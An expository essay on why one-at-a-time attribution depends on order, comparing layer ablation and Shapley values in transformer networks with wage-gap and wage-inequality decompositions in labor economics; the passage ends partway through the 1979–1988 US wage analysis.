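# Order dependence in attributing a model's output to its layers, compared with decomposition in economics

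## Why one-at-a-time attribution depends on the order

Attribution means dividing an outcome among the things that produced it. Economists do this when they ask how much of a change in wages came from schooling and how much from a lower minimum wage. Neural network researchers do it when they ask which of a network's layers, the processing steps an input passes through in order, produced a particular answer. Both usually aim at a decomposition, which splits the total difference between a baseline and the actual state into one part per factor. The baseline is a reference state, such as an earlier year or a network with its layers off.

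The obvious way to get the parts is sequential decomposition: start at the baseline, move the factors to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change it brings. The shares always sum exactly to the total, but a factor's share can depend on when it is moved. Economists have worked with this property, called order dependence, for decades. It can also arise in a neural network with as few as two layers.

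### Two layers, two answers

Suppose a network has two layers, A and B, that can each be turned on or off, and its output is a single number.

| Active layers | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 6 |

Turning on layer A first raises the output from 0 to 2, so A gets 2. Turning on layer B then raises it to 6, so B gets 4. In the reverse order, B gets 1 and A gets 5. Both attributions add up to 6 and neither contains a mistake, but B is the more important layer in the first and A is in the second.

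A layer's first-in effect is what it adds when it goes before all others, and its last-in effect is what it adds when it goes after them. These are 2 and 5 for A, and 1 and 4 for B. The difference is 3 for both layers because their interaction is 3, which is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting what each layer does alone (6 − 2 − 1). The interaction comes from the two layers together, but a sequential decomposition must assign all of it to whichever layer comes second.

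Measuring each layer separately instead of in sequence does not help much, because the effects no longer sum to the total. Measuring each layer alone against the baseline gives effects that sum to 3, half of the total, while removing each layer from the full network gives effects that sum to 9. *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (2021) describes the first method for insurers. The result no longer depends on the order, but it leaves a joint item that cannot be assigned to any single source of risk. In practice, this seems to matter quite a lot for insurers, because rules such as the European Union's Solvency 2 require them to split each year's profit or loss among risk factors like interest rates and exchange rates. Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, tested the methods on market data from 2003 to 2022. They found that one-at-a-time effects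 could leave a significant profit or loss unexplained, and that the sequential shares depended significantly on the order.

Interactions can also be negative. Suppose that either layer alone yields 6 and both together still yield 6. The layer added first then gets all the credit. Removing either layer by itself from the full network leaves the output at 6, so someone who tests the layers this way may conclude that neither matters.

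### Any number of factors

Let *N* be a set of *n* factors. For every subset *S*, write *v(S)* for the outcome when the factors in *S* have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline, counted from the baseline so that *v*(∅) = 0. "Baseline" need not mean "absent". In *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, a layer's baseline is a narrower version of the same layer. An order of switching gives factor *i* the share

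$$v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P),$$

where *P* is the set of factors that come before *i*. The shares form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only *v(N)* survives. There are *n*! orders and therefore up to *n*! different decompositions. Nothing in the mathematics singles one out, as Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, observes.

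All the orders agree exactly when *v* is additive, that is, when

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v(\{i\}) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

If *v* is additive, a factor makes the same change wherever it comes in the order. Conversely, suppose each factor *i* gets the same share in every order. For any set *S* without *i*, one order puts the members of *S* first and *i* next, and another puts *i* first. So *v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)* must equal *v({i})*, and building up a set one member at a time then gives the sum above.

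With three or more factors, checking pairs is not enough. Imagine three layers that yield 1 when all are on and 0 otherwise. Every pair has zero interaction, and still the last layer to go on gets all the credit. The general definition assigns an interaction to every set *T* of factors:

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

For a pair, this is the earlier 6 − 2 − 1. Summing *I_T* over all subsets *T* of *S* gives *v(S)*, so *v* is additive when every interaction among two or more factors is zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the components of a language model.

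Changing the order can change the sign of a factor's share as well as its size. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model on the passenger list of the *Titanic* and asked why it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They started from the model's average prediction and filled in the boy's details one by one. In both orders they filled in his sex first, which lowered the prediction by 19 percentage points. When ticket class came next, it lowered the prediction by another 6.6 points, and age then raised it by 81.2. When age came before class, age raised the prediction by 26.6 points and class raised it by 48. Each of these two details adds 54.6 points more when it comes after the other, and this difference is their interaction once the boy's sex is filled in.

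### Averaging over the orders

If no order has a better claim than the rest, one can use them all. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, is a factor's share averaged over every order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* precede *i*. With two layers there are two orders, so A's share is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and B's is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which again add up to 6. Each share is the layer's stand-alone effect plus 1.5, which is half of the interaction. For larger sets too, the Shapley value divides *I_T* equally among the members of *T*.

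*Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) built a general framework for economists on this value. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists the four requirements that only this value meets. The shares must add up to the total, must not depend on the order of the factors (symmetry), and must be linear in the function being decomposed. A factor that never changes the outcome must get zero. These requirements are reasonable, but they are requirements on a rule for dividing credit. The interaction is split equally because of the symmetry requirement, and no fact about A or B supports that over, say, a two-to-one split. The average also loses information. A network in which A alone yields 3.5, B alone 2.5 and both together 6 has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are the same 3.5 and 2.5.

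Computing exact Shapley values takes far fewer runs of the network than there are orders. A layer's share in any order depends on which layers come before it but not on their sequence, so one run per subset of layers is enough. Twelve layers have 479,001,600 orders but only 4,096 subsets. *TACTICL* (2026), which compresses transformer models for tabular data, evaluates every combination of layers and computes exact Shapley values from the results. The values vary a lot between datasets, so even an exact score that doesn't depend on order may not carry over from one task to another.

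Each extra layer doubles the number of subsets, and at 96 layers there are about 8 × 10²⁸. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) works through the orders for three layers and then runs into this combinatorial explosion. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the computation by removing at most four layers at a time and sampling only layers close to one another, on the assumption that distant layers interact weakly. That assumption may well be wrong. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) argues that the components experimenters tend to study, which are chosen because they matter causally, probably interact more with distant parts of the network than with the MLP in their own layer. The evidence is thin, but it is enough to make sampling only nearby layers look risky. On Qwen2.5-1.5B,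 a small language model, Khemais found a nonzero interaction between components of different layers in three of five test cases.

### Correlation and interaction

Order can matter for two quite different reasons, and only one of them goes away with better data.

The first cause of order dependence is correlation among the factors. Suppose an outcome *y* is the sum of *x₁* and *x₂*, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6 in the observed data. A common measure of explanatory power is *R²*, the proportion of the variance of *y* that a regression accounts for. With *x₁* alone, *R²* is 0.8, and adding *x₂* raises it to 1. So *x₁* is credited with 0.8 and *x₂* with 0.2, and these shares are swapped if *x₂* goes first, even though both contribute to *y* in the same way. If the correlation were zero, each would be credited with 0.5 in either order. Audoly and colleagues use *R²*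 as an example of a nonlinear quantity that comes out of a linear model, but here the order matters only because *x₁* and *x₂* are correlated.

The analyst's problem in such a case is statistical. High values of *x₁* mostly occur with high values of *x₂*, so the data contain few cases that separate their effects. An experimenter who could set both factors independently would find that one more unit of either adds one unit to *y*, whatever the value of the other. The two factors would still share part of the variance of *y* in the original data, but each would have a single effect on *y*.

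The second reason is interaction in the function itself, as in the two-layer network. The table's four rows fully describe what the two switches do, so more data or a better experiment would not change the fact that A gets 2 in one order and 5 in the other. *Why did the distribution change*, a paper on attributing changes in data to their causes, assumes that each causal mechanism can change without affecting the others. Even then, the impact of changing one depends on which others have already changed, so the paper uses the Shapley value.

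Shapley values come in two versions, which differ in how they fill in missing inputs to work out what a model does without them. One version uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, and the other uses values drawn regardless of the known inputs. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) describes the first as explaining the data and the second as explaining the model, and adopts the second.

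In a neural network, order dependence is more likely to come from interaction between layers than from correlation. The researcher has all the model's weights and can run the same input through it repeatedly with any set of layers on or off. Two layers may well be active together on most ordinary text, but this correlation comes from the text, and changing one layer while leaving the other alone breaks it. Correlation can return if the researcher replaces a layer's output with an average over a dataset. Interventions don't remove the interaction, because they are how researchers measure it.

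### What a transformer adds up

Whether layers interact depends on how the network combines their outputs. In the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, the outputs appear at first to be simply added together. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the standard account. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, also called blocks.

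Each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The softmax function turns raw scores into these weights, which are positive and sum to 1. A layer has several heads, each with its own weights. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), which works on each position separately. In the textbook version, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets all negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each part, a step called layer norm rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits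 into probabilities for the next token.

Attention and MLP do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add their outputs to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. If *x₀* is the token vector and *f₁*, *f₂* and so on are the layers, the stream after *L* layers is

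$$x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1}).$$

If we ignore the final layer norm, the logits are a matrix times this sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per layer. This seems to give a decomposition without requiring a choice of order.

The order is in there all the same. The input of *f₂* is *x₁*, and *x₁* already contains the output of *f₁*. Return to layers A and B, let B sit above A, and count only what each adds to the output. A adds 2. B adds 4 if A has written to the stream and 1 if it has not. The interaction is the difference between these two outputs of B,

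$$B(x_0 + A(x_0)) - B(x_0) = 4 - 1 = 3,$$

and it is zero only if A's contribution makes no difference to what B adds. Someone who reads the terms off the finished sum will report 2 for A and 4 for B, which is the sequential decomposition with A first. The same is true at any depth: the terms of the sum are the shares that result from turning the layers on from bottom to top. They add up, and each is a correct record of what the layer wrote in that run. But the 4 includes 3 that B would not have written without A.

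This happens even when B is linear. For example, a layer that doubles whatever is in the stream will write more when an earlier layer has written something. Elhage and colleagues show this interaction explicitly for small transformers without MLPs. For given attention weights, they expand the whole model into a sum over paths, some of which run through two heads in different layers. These paths, called "virtual attention heads", are products of the two heads' terms, so they vanish when either head is missing.

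Nonlinearity adds interactions even between components that do not read each other's output. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and two earlier heads each contribute 2 to that input. Either head alone produces nothing, but together they produce 1. The softmax has a similar effect, since more weight on one token means less on the others. So does layer norm, which divides by the spread of the whole vector and so shrinks one component's contribution when another's grows. The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues does not cover these interactions. It treats the attention weights as given, although they depend on what earlier layers wrote, and it leaves out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

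In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the size of this second kind of interaction. When the prompt changes, the interaction between a component and the part of the stream that bypasses it is at most the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the bypassing part moves, and the greatest curvature of the function from the stream to the model's output. The interaction is zero if the later layers act as a straight-line function over that range.

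Some transformers are additive. The compiler Tracr turns small hand-written programs into transformers that keep each program variable in a separate part of the stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tested. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this separation, and results for trained models differ. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and from sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

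Gong and colleagues report that removing the three heads that mainly write the right name changes this margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. These heads show, in a real model, the same redundancy as the pair of layers described earlier. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats such non-additivity as the characteristic sign of redundancy.

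Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with those from a second prompt in which no name occurs twice. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect attributed to the other 118 heads therefore depends on the order of replacement. Replacing their outputs first, with the circuit intact, lowers the margin by 1.44, while replacing them after the circuit's raises it by 1.08.

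## Wage gaps: adding explanations to a regression one at a time

Order dependence also arises in labor economics, in a case with two factors like the network with layers A and B. In a typical wage survey, men earn more than women on average. Part of that gap may come from differences in characteristics such as schooling and work experience, and part from differences in what employers pay men and women for those characteristics. Evelyn Kitagawa developed a method for separating the two parts in demography in 1955. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder brought it into economics, where it is usually called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

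### Characteristics and returns

The analyst fits two linear regressions of log wages, one for men and one for women. The coefficients, or returns, give the change in log wage that goes with one more unit of each characteristic. Let *X̄ₘ* and *X̄_f* be the average characteristics of men and women, including a constant, and let *βₘ* and *β_f* be their coefficients. A least-squares regression passes through the averages of its data, so the two mean log wages are exactly *X̄ₘβₘ* and *X̄_fβ_f*, and the gap between them is

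$$\bar X_m\beta_m-\bar X_f\beta_f=\underbrace{(\bar X_m-\bar X_f)\,\beta_m}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{\bar X_f\,(\beta_m-\beta_f)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

The explained part is the difference in characteristics between men and women, valued at men's returns. The unexplained part is what women would gain if their present characteristics earned men's returns. People often read the unexplained part as discrimination, but it also includes the effect of anything the regression leaves out.

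This version takes men as the reference group. With women as the reference group, the same gap is

$$(\bar X_m-\bar X_f)\,\beta_f+\bar X_m\,(\beta_m-\beta_f).$$

Both versions are sequential decompositions with women's average wage as the baseline. Switching returns before characteristics gives the version with men as the reference group, and the reverse order gives the version with women.

Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, compute both for American workers aged 35 to 43 in 2000. The data come from the NLSY79, a survey that has followed the same people since 1979. The gap is 0.233 log points, so a typical man's hourly wage is about 26% above a typical woman's.

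| Order of switching | Characteristics (explained) | Returns (unexplained) |
|---|---|---|
| returns first (men as reference) | 0.197 | 0.036 |
| characteristics first (women as reference) | 0.136 | 0.097 |

The unexplained part of the wage gap is too small to distinguish statistically from zero when men are the reference group, but it is about 40% of the gap and clearly different from zero when women are. An economist who reported only one of these results could reach either conclusion from the same data.

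The rows differ because wages are a product of characteristics and returns. Both differ between men and women, which creates an interaction term, here (*X̄ₘ* − *X̄_f*)(*βₘ* − *β_f*) = 0.061. Jann, whose software Fortin and colleagues use, sets out a three-fold decomposition that reports this term separately. Starting from women, it gives 0.136 for characteristics, 0.036 for returns and 0.061 for the interaction. The result no longer depends on the order, but it still depends on the baseline. Starting from men, the same gap splits into 0.197 for characteristics, 0.097 for returns and −0.061 for the interaction.

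Most of the interaction comes from part-time work, which makes up 13.5% of women's working lives in this sample and 4.9% of men's. The coefficient on the part-time share is −0.749 in the men's regression and −0.197 in the women's, so the same difference in part-time work accounts for 0.064 log points at men's returns and 0.017 at women's. The gap between those two figures is more than three quarters of the difference between the two rows.

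The disagreement between the two rows can be treated as information rather than a defect. Women's extra part-time work would be associated with a large wage loss if employers paid women as they pay men, but it is associated with a small loss at the returns women actually get. Both rows are needed to see this. Fortin and colleagues similarly treat the choice of reference group as a choice of a meaningful counterfactual, with no right answer.

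Economic theory can help in choosing the reference wages. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, describe a 1988 argument by David Neumark. Men's wages are the right reference if employers underpay women and pay men fairly, and women's wages are the right reference if employers pay women fairly and overpay men. Researchers cannot tell from wage data alone which kind of employer is more common, and many studies report both results.

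Averaging the results from the two orders gives the Shapley values, about 0.167 for characteristics and 0.066 for returns. Fortin and colleagues get the same figures when they value characteristics using a weighted sum of the two sets of coefficients, because their sample has almost equal numbers of men and women.

### Splitting the parts further

The explained part is a sum with one term per characteristic. At men's returns, lifetime work experience (which includes the part-time share) accounts for 0.137 of the explained 0.197. If all the characteristics are in the regression together, their order doesn't matter, but this depends on decomposing a mean with a linear regression. For whole wage distributions, the results of reweighting methods generally depend on the order, while influence-function regressions avoid this by using a local approximation.

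The unexplained part also splits into terms, but these can depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Every worker belongs to some industry, so a regression with a constant cannot have a separate coefficient for every industry. The analyst leaves one industry out and measures the others relative to it. When Fortin and colleagues omit the sector that includes construction and utilities, differences in the returns to industry contribute −0.092 to the unexplained part and the constant contributes 0.128. When they omit education, health and public administration instead, the returns to industry contribute 0.014 and the constant 0.022.

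Both pairs sum to 0.036, but the contribution of industry has changed sign, and no data could settle which figure is right. Economists have proposed forcing the industry coefficients to average zero, so that the result doesn't depend on the omitted category. Fortin and colleagues doubt that this is better, since the resulting numbers may have no simple meaning and may vary from sample to sample. They prefer an omitted category that readers can interpret, such as high school graduates when comparing education levels.

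### Adding covariates in sequence

Many researchers fit a single regression for everybody, with gender as one of the explanatory variables. They then add other variables, called covariates, and track the coefficient on gender. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when they add education, they attribute 0.05 of the gap to education. Each covariate has the same coefficient for men and women, so the wage equation has no interaction between characteristics and returns. The order in which covariates are added still affects how much of the gap is attributed to each, here because the covariates are correlated.

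*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the Python regression package PyFixest, uses 4,165 observations for 1976 to 1982 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), an American household survey. The raw wage gap between men and women is 0.474 log points. Adding six covariates to the regression reduces it to 0.410, so together they account for 0.064. The table shows how much the gender coefficient falls as each covariate is added, with negative numbers where it rises. The last column shows the shares derived below, which don't depend on the order.

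| Covariate | Education first, ethnicity last | Ethnicity first, then education | Gelbach's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

(The last column misses its total by 0.001 because of rounding.)

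Ethnicity accounts for 0.038 if it is added first and 0.022 if it is added last. Education accounts for nothing if it is added first and −0.014 if it is added after ethnicity. Men and women in the sample have almost the same average schooling, so adding education to a regression on gender alone leaves the wage gap unchanged. But the men are about 17 percentage points more likely than the women to belong to the ethnic category labeled "other", whose members have more schooling and higher wages. Within an ethnic category, men have about a fifth of a year less schooling than women, so adding education after ethnicity increases the unexplained wage gap.

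Gelbach (2016) notes in *When Do Covariates Matter?* that researchers add covariates one at a time either to check whether a coefficient is robust or to account for how much each covariate matters. Order dependence is especially damaging for the second purpose, and the results of Gelbach's own application, to the wage gap between black and white workers in the NLSY, are sensitive to the order in which covariates are added.

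### Taking every coefficient from the full regression

Gelbach's remedy starts from the omitted-variable formula, a standard result about what happens to one coefficient when other variables are missing. Let *D* be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let *X₁*, …, *X_K* be the covariates. The full regression is

$$Y = a + bD + \sum_k \beta_k X_k + e.$$

Now regress each covariate on gender alone. This auxiliary regression is

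$$X_k = c_k + \Gamma_k D + r_k,$$

and with only two groups, *Γ_k* is simply the difference between men's and women's averages of *X_k*. Substituting it into the full regression gives

$$Y = \Bigl(a+\sum_k\beta_k c_k\Bigr) + \Bigl(b+\sum_k\Gamma_k\beta_k\Bigr)D + \Bigl(e+\sum_k\beta_k r_k\Bigr).$$

Least squares makes *e* and every *r_k* uncorrelated with *D*, so this must be the short regression of wages on gender alone. If *b₀* is its gender coefficient, then

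$$b_0 - b = \sum_k \Gamma_k\beta_k.$$

The share of covariate *k* is *Γ_kβ_k*. It doesn't depend on the order in which covariates are added, because every *β_k* comes from the same full regression and every *Γ_k* comes from a regression that contains no other covariate. The shares add up because the equation is an identity.

For ethnicity, *Γ* is about 0.171 and the coefficient in the full regression is 0.133, so the share is their product, 0.023. Adding ethnicity first gives a larger share, 0.038, because the same 0.171 is multiplied by 0.227, the coefficient on ethnicity without other covariates. That coefficient is larger because ethnicity then stands in for schooling and other characteristics correlated with it.

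Gelbach's share differs from the last-in effect, even though the two figures for ethnicity are close. Adding *X_k* last changes the gender coefficient by *Γ̃_kβ_k*, where *Γ̃_k* comes from a regression of *X_k* on gender and all the other covariates. Gelbach's share instead uses *Γ_k*, which comes from a regression of *X_k* on gender alone.

Gelbach's decomposition gives the survey year a share of zero, because men and women appear in the same proportions every year and *Γ* is therefore zero. But adding the year last raises the gender coefficient from 0.404 to 0.410. Wages rose over the period while the workers in the panel gained experience, so without the year, the coefficients on experience include some of the general rise in wages. Adding the year lowers those coefficients, so men's greater experience explains less of the wage gap.

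Gelbach's shares and Shapley values don't depend on order, but they can differ, so removing order dependence doesn't by itself determine the answer. Adding only education and ethnicity lowers the gender coefficient from 0.474 to 0.450. The Shapley value, which here averages the two orders, is −0.007 for education and 0.031 for ethnicity, while Gelbach's formula gives about 0.001 and 0.024. Both methods give shares that sum to the total change, but education's share has a different sign in each. Gelbach's share for education depends on the schooling of all men and all women, which is nearly equal. The Shapley value puts half its weight on a comparison within ethnic categories, where men have less schooling.

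The choice of reference group also still matters. With two groups, Gelbach's shares are the terms of an Oaxaca-Blinder explained part that values characteristics at coefficients from the pooled sample. In the NLSY79 example, Fortin and colleagues find that pooled coefficients explain 0.142 of the gap, compared with 0.136 at women's returns and 0.197 at men's. To let returns differ by gender, an analyst can add the product of gender and each covariate to the full regression. Gelbach points out that his method includes the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and adding these terms produces either version of it. The explained part uses women's returns if *D* marks men and men's returns if *D* marks women.

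### Reading the shares as causes

An order-free share still depends on which covariates the analyst includes. In the PSID regression, the survey year has a share of exactly zero, but the other five covariates account for 0.064 when it is included and 0.070 when it is left out.

Larger differences appear between studies. Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, also apply Oaxaca-Blinder to wages for 2000 from the NLSY79, with men as the reference group. They find that characteristics explain 28% of the gap, compared with 85% in Fortin and colleagues. The samples differ somewhat, and so do the covariates. Fortin and colleagues include aptitude test scores and whether a worker ever left the labor force for family reasons. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, but the choice of data and covariates can evidently matter more than the choice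 of reference group.

A deeper problem is that some covariates may be consequences of gender. Suppose employers keep women out of well-paid occupations and then pay men and women in each occupation equally. A regression that includes occupation would count the resulting gap as explained, although discrimination caused all of it. Huber (2015), in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps*, argues that conventional decompositions in effect assume a causal model that is probably too simple. Fortin and colleagues warn that controlling for a characteristic affected by gender removes gender's indirect effect through that characteristic and leaves only a partial effect.

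They add that nobody can assign gender as a treatment, which makes even the unexplained part hard to interpret causally. A decomposition also changes workers' characteristics while holding the returns to them fixed, which assumes that the labor market would not react. The economist H. Gregg Lewis raised this objection about trade unions in the 1960s, arguing that abolishing them would probably change nonunion wages too, so present nonunion wages are a poor guide to wages in a world without unions.

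Huber and Solovyeva try to state the causal question exactly. Let *Y(g, X(g′))* be the wage of a person of gender *g* with the characteristics that gender *g′* would have led to. The total effect is then

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(1,X(1))]-E[Y(0,X(0))] ={}& \underbrace{E[Y(1,X(1))]-E[Y(1,X(0))]}_{\text{indirect, through characteristics}}\\
&+\underbrace{E[Y(1,X(0))]-E[Y(0,X(0))]}_{\text{direct}}.
\end{aligned}$$

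The explained part equals the indirect effect only under strong assumptions. Wages must be linear in the characteristics, and no unmeasured factor can influence both gender and wages, or both characteristics and wages among people of the same gender. Even then, the middle term could just as well be *E[Y(0, X(1))]*, so the choice of reference group remains. Better causal inference can justify calling the parts effects, but it doesn't remove the interaction between them.

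Their five methods relax the assumptions step by step:

| Method | Total gap | Explained | Explained, % of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca-Blinder | 0.299 | 0.083 | 27.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.293 | 0.109 | 37.1 |
| Reweighting, with family background | 0.264 | 0.093 | 35.2 |
| The same, correcting for who works | 0.365 | 0.092 | 25.3 |
| The same, using children as an instrument | 0.137 | −0.014 | −10.3 |

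Reweighting avoids the straight-line assumption by giving more weight to men whose characteristics are common among women. Family background covers factors fixed at or before birth, such as race and parents' education. Correcting for who works matters because the other methods use only the wages of people who had worked at least 1,000 hours in the previous year, a group that includes 87% of the men but only 70% of the women. The last method makes this correction using the number of young children as an instrument, a variable that should affect whether people work but not what they earn. None of its estimates is statistically significant, and Huber and Solovyeva find the negative one implausible.

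The other four methods agree more closely than their percentages suggest. Their estimates of the explained part range from 0.083 to 0.109, which is close given standard errors of 0.02 to 0.045. Each method's explained and unexplained parts add up to its own estimate of the total gap, which varies more, from 0.264 to 0.365. The results also depend on the covariates. When Huber and Solovyeva drop job and marriage histories and the more flexible terms, keeping only current characteristics as many studies do, the explained share falls to 21–26% for these four methods. Their advice to be cautious about basing policy on such results seems right, particularly for anyone who wants to interpret the unexplained part as the amount of discrimination.

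Flachaire and Picard use machine learning to address a different weakness. Estimating what a woman would earn at men's returns requires comparable men, and there may not be any. They cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages. Linear regression extrapolates beyond the data in such cases. Reweighting methods usually drop the people without a match, and the results are sensitive to the cutoff the analyst chooses for a match.

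Flachaire and Picard avoid both by changing the reference wage. Write *Y(1)* for what a person would earn under men's pay and *Y(0)* for what the same person would earn under women's pay. The new reference generalizes a proposal of Neumark's:

$$Y(2)=w_X\,Y(1)+(1-w_X)\,Y(0),$$

where *w_X* is the proportion of men among people with characteristics *X*. For a profile that is 90% male, the reference lies close to men's pay. If group membership is unrelated to potential wages once *X* is known, the expected reference wage equals the average observed wage of everyone with that profile, so no one needs a match in the other group. The gap then has an explained part, an unexplained advantage for men and an unexplained disadvantage for women.

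Double machine learning uses flexible models to estimate the average wage and the probability of being male for each profile. It combines the two estimates so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimated gap, and it fits the models and computes the gap on separate parts of the data. The method allows for curved relationships and many covariates while keeping the standard errors valid.

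The new reference wage can hide discrimination. If only women hold a certain kind of job, the reference wage for that job is what those women already earn, so the estimated discrimination there is zero, however low the pay. Irrelevant covariates can also severely distort the decomposition. If an analyst adds a variable that has no influence on pay but identifies a person's sex almost perfectly, *w_X* is close to 1 for men and close to 0 for women, everyone's reference wage is close to their actual wage, and almost the entire gap moves into the explained part.

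## US wage inequality, 1979 to 1988, decomposed forwards and backwards

Wage inequality in the United States rose sharply in the 1980s, and economists disagreed about the main cause. Lemieux (2013) lists several of the studies. One attributed much of the increase among men to higher returns to skill, another found that the falling real value of the minimum wage was important, and two later ones attributed most of the increase to the minimum wage. The studies used different methods, so their results are hard to compare.

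In the second of these studies, *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) ran the same decomposition in two opposite orders, which shows how much the order matters. They set out to explain the change in the whole distribution of hourly wages, whereas Oaxaca-Blinder explains only a difference between averages. Their data come from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, which has wages for about 150,000 workers a year from 1979 on. The main 1979 files don't record union membership, so for that year they matched about 35,000 workers to a supplement that does.

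Between 1979 and 1988 the minimum wage lost 27% of its real value, and the unionization rate among men fell by 39%. Over the same years the standard deviation of log wages, a common measure of inequality, rose by 0.072 among men and 0.090 among women.

### Reweighting the workers of 1988

To find the effect of the decline in unions, DiNardo and colleagues estimate what the 1988 wage distribution would have been with the unionization of 1979. They do this by reweighting the workers in the 1988 survey. Among men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% were in unions in 1979 and 35% in 1988. Each union member in the 1988 sample gets a weight of 0.47/0.35, or about 1.34, and each nonunion worker a weight of 0.53/0.65, or about 0.82. Out of every 100 such men, the 35 union members now count as 47 and the other 65 count as 53, but their wages don't change. The analyst then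 computes the standard deviation, or any other statistic, from the reweighted sample. The effect of the decline in unions is the difference between this figure and the one from the original 1988 sample.

In the full sample, the weight also depends on a worker's other attributes *x*, such as schooling, experience, occupation and industry. For a union member it is

$$\psi_{u|x}=\frac{\Pr(\text{union}\mid x,\,1979)}{\Pr(\text{union}\mid x,\,1988)},$$

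and for a nonunion worker it is the same ratio with the probabilities of not being in a union. Fortin and colleagues, whose survey of decomposition methods shares two authors with the 1996 study, explain why *x* has to be there. If manufacturing is heavily unionized and shrinks, the overall unionization rate falls even when no industry becomes less unionized. Weights based on the overall rate would attribute the effects of this industrial change to unions.

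Restoring the other attributes to their 1979 distribution is harder. The weight should be the ratio of how common a worker's profile was in 1979 to how common it was in 1988, but with so many attributes, most profiles occur rarely or never in the data. Autor (2015), in *Wage Density Decompositions*, gives a clear account of how DiNardo and colleagues get around this with Bayes' rule. They pool the two years and fit a model that predicts, from a worker's attributes, which year the worker comes from. The weight is then

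$$\psi_x=\frac{\Pr(1979\mid x)}{\Pr(1988\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(1988)}{\Pr(1979)}.$$

If the sample has equal numbers of workers from the two years, and two thirds of those with a certain profile come from 1979, the weight for that profile is 2.

The minimum wage is not an attribute of a worker, so it needs a different method. DiNardo and colleagues replace the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part of the 1979 distribution, adjusted for changes in the workforce. They assume that the minimum wage doesn't affect wages above it, that its real value alone determines the shape of the distribution below it, and that it doesn't cause anyone to lose a job. They argue that if the first or last assumption is wrong, the true effect on inequality is larger than their estimate.

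To account for supply and demand, they divide the workforce into 32 groups by gender, education and experience. They use a regression to estimate how much changes in supply and demand moved each group's average wage, and subtract this movement from the 1988 wages.

### Four factors and a residual

The decomposition starts with the 1988 wage distribution and restores 1979 conditions one at a time, first the minimum wage, then unionization, then the other attributes, and then supply and demand. The residual is the remaining difference between the result and the actual 1979 distribution, and it includes any effect of new technology that favors skilled workers.

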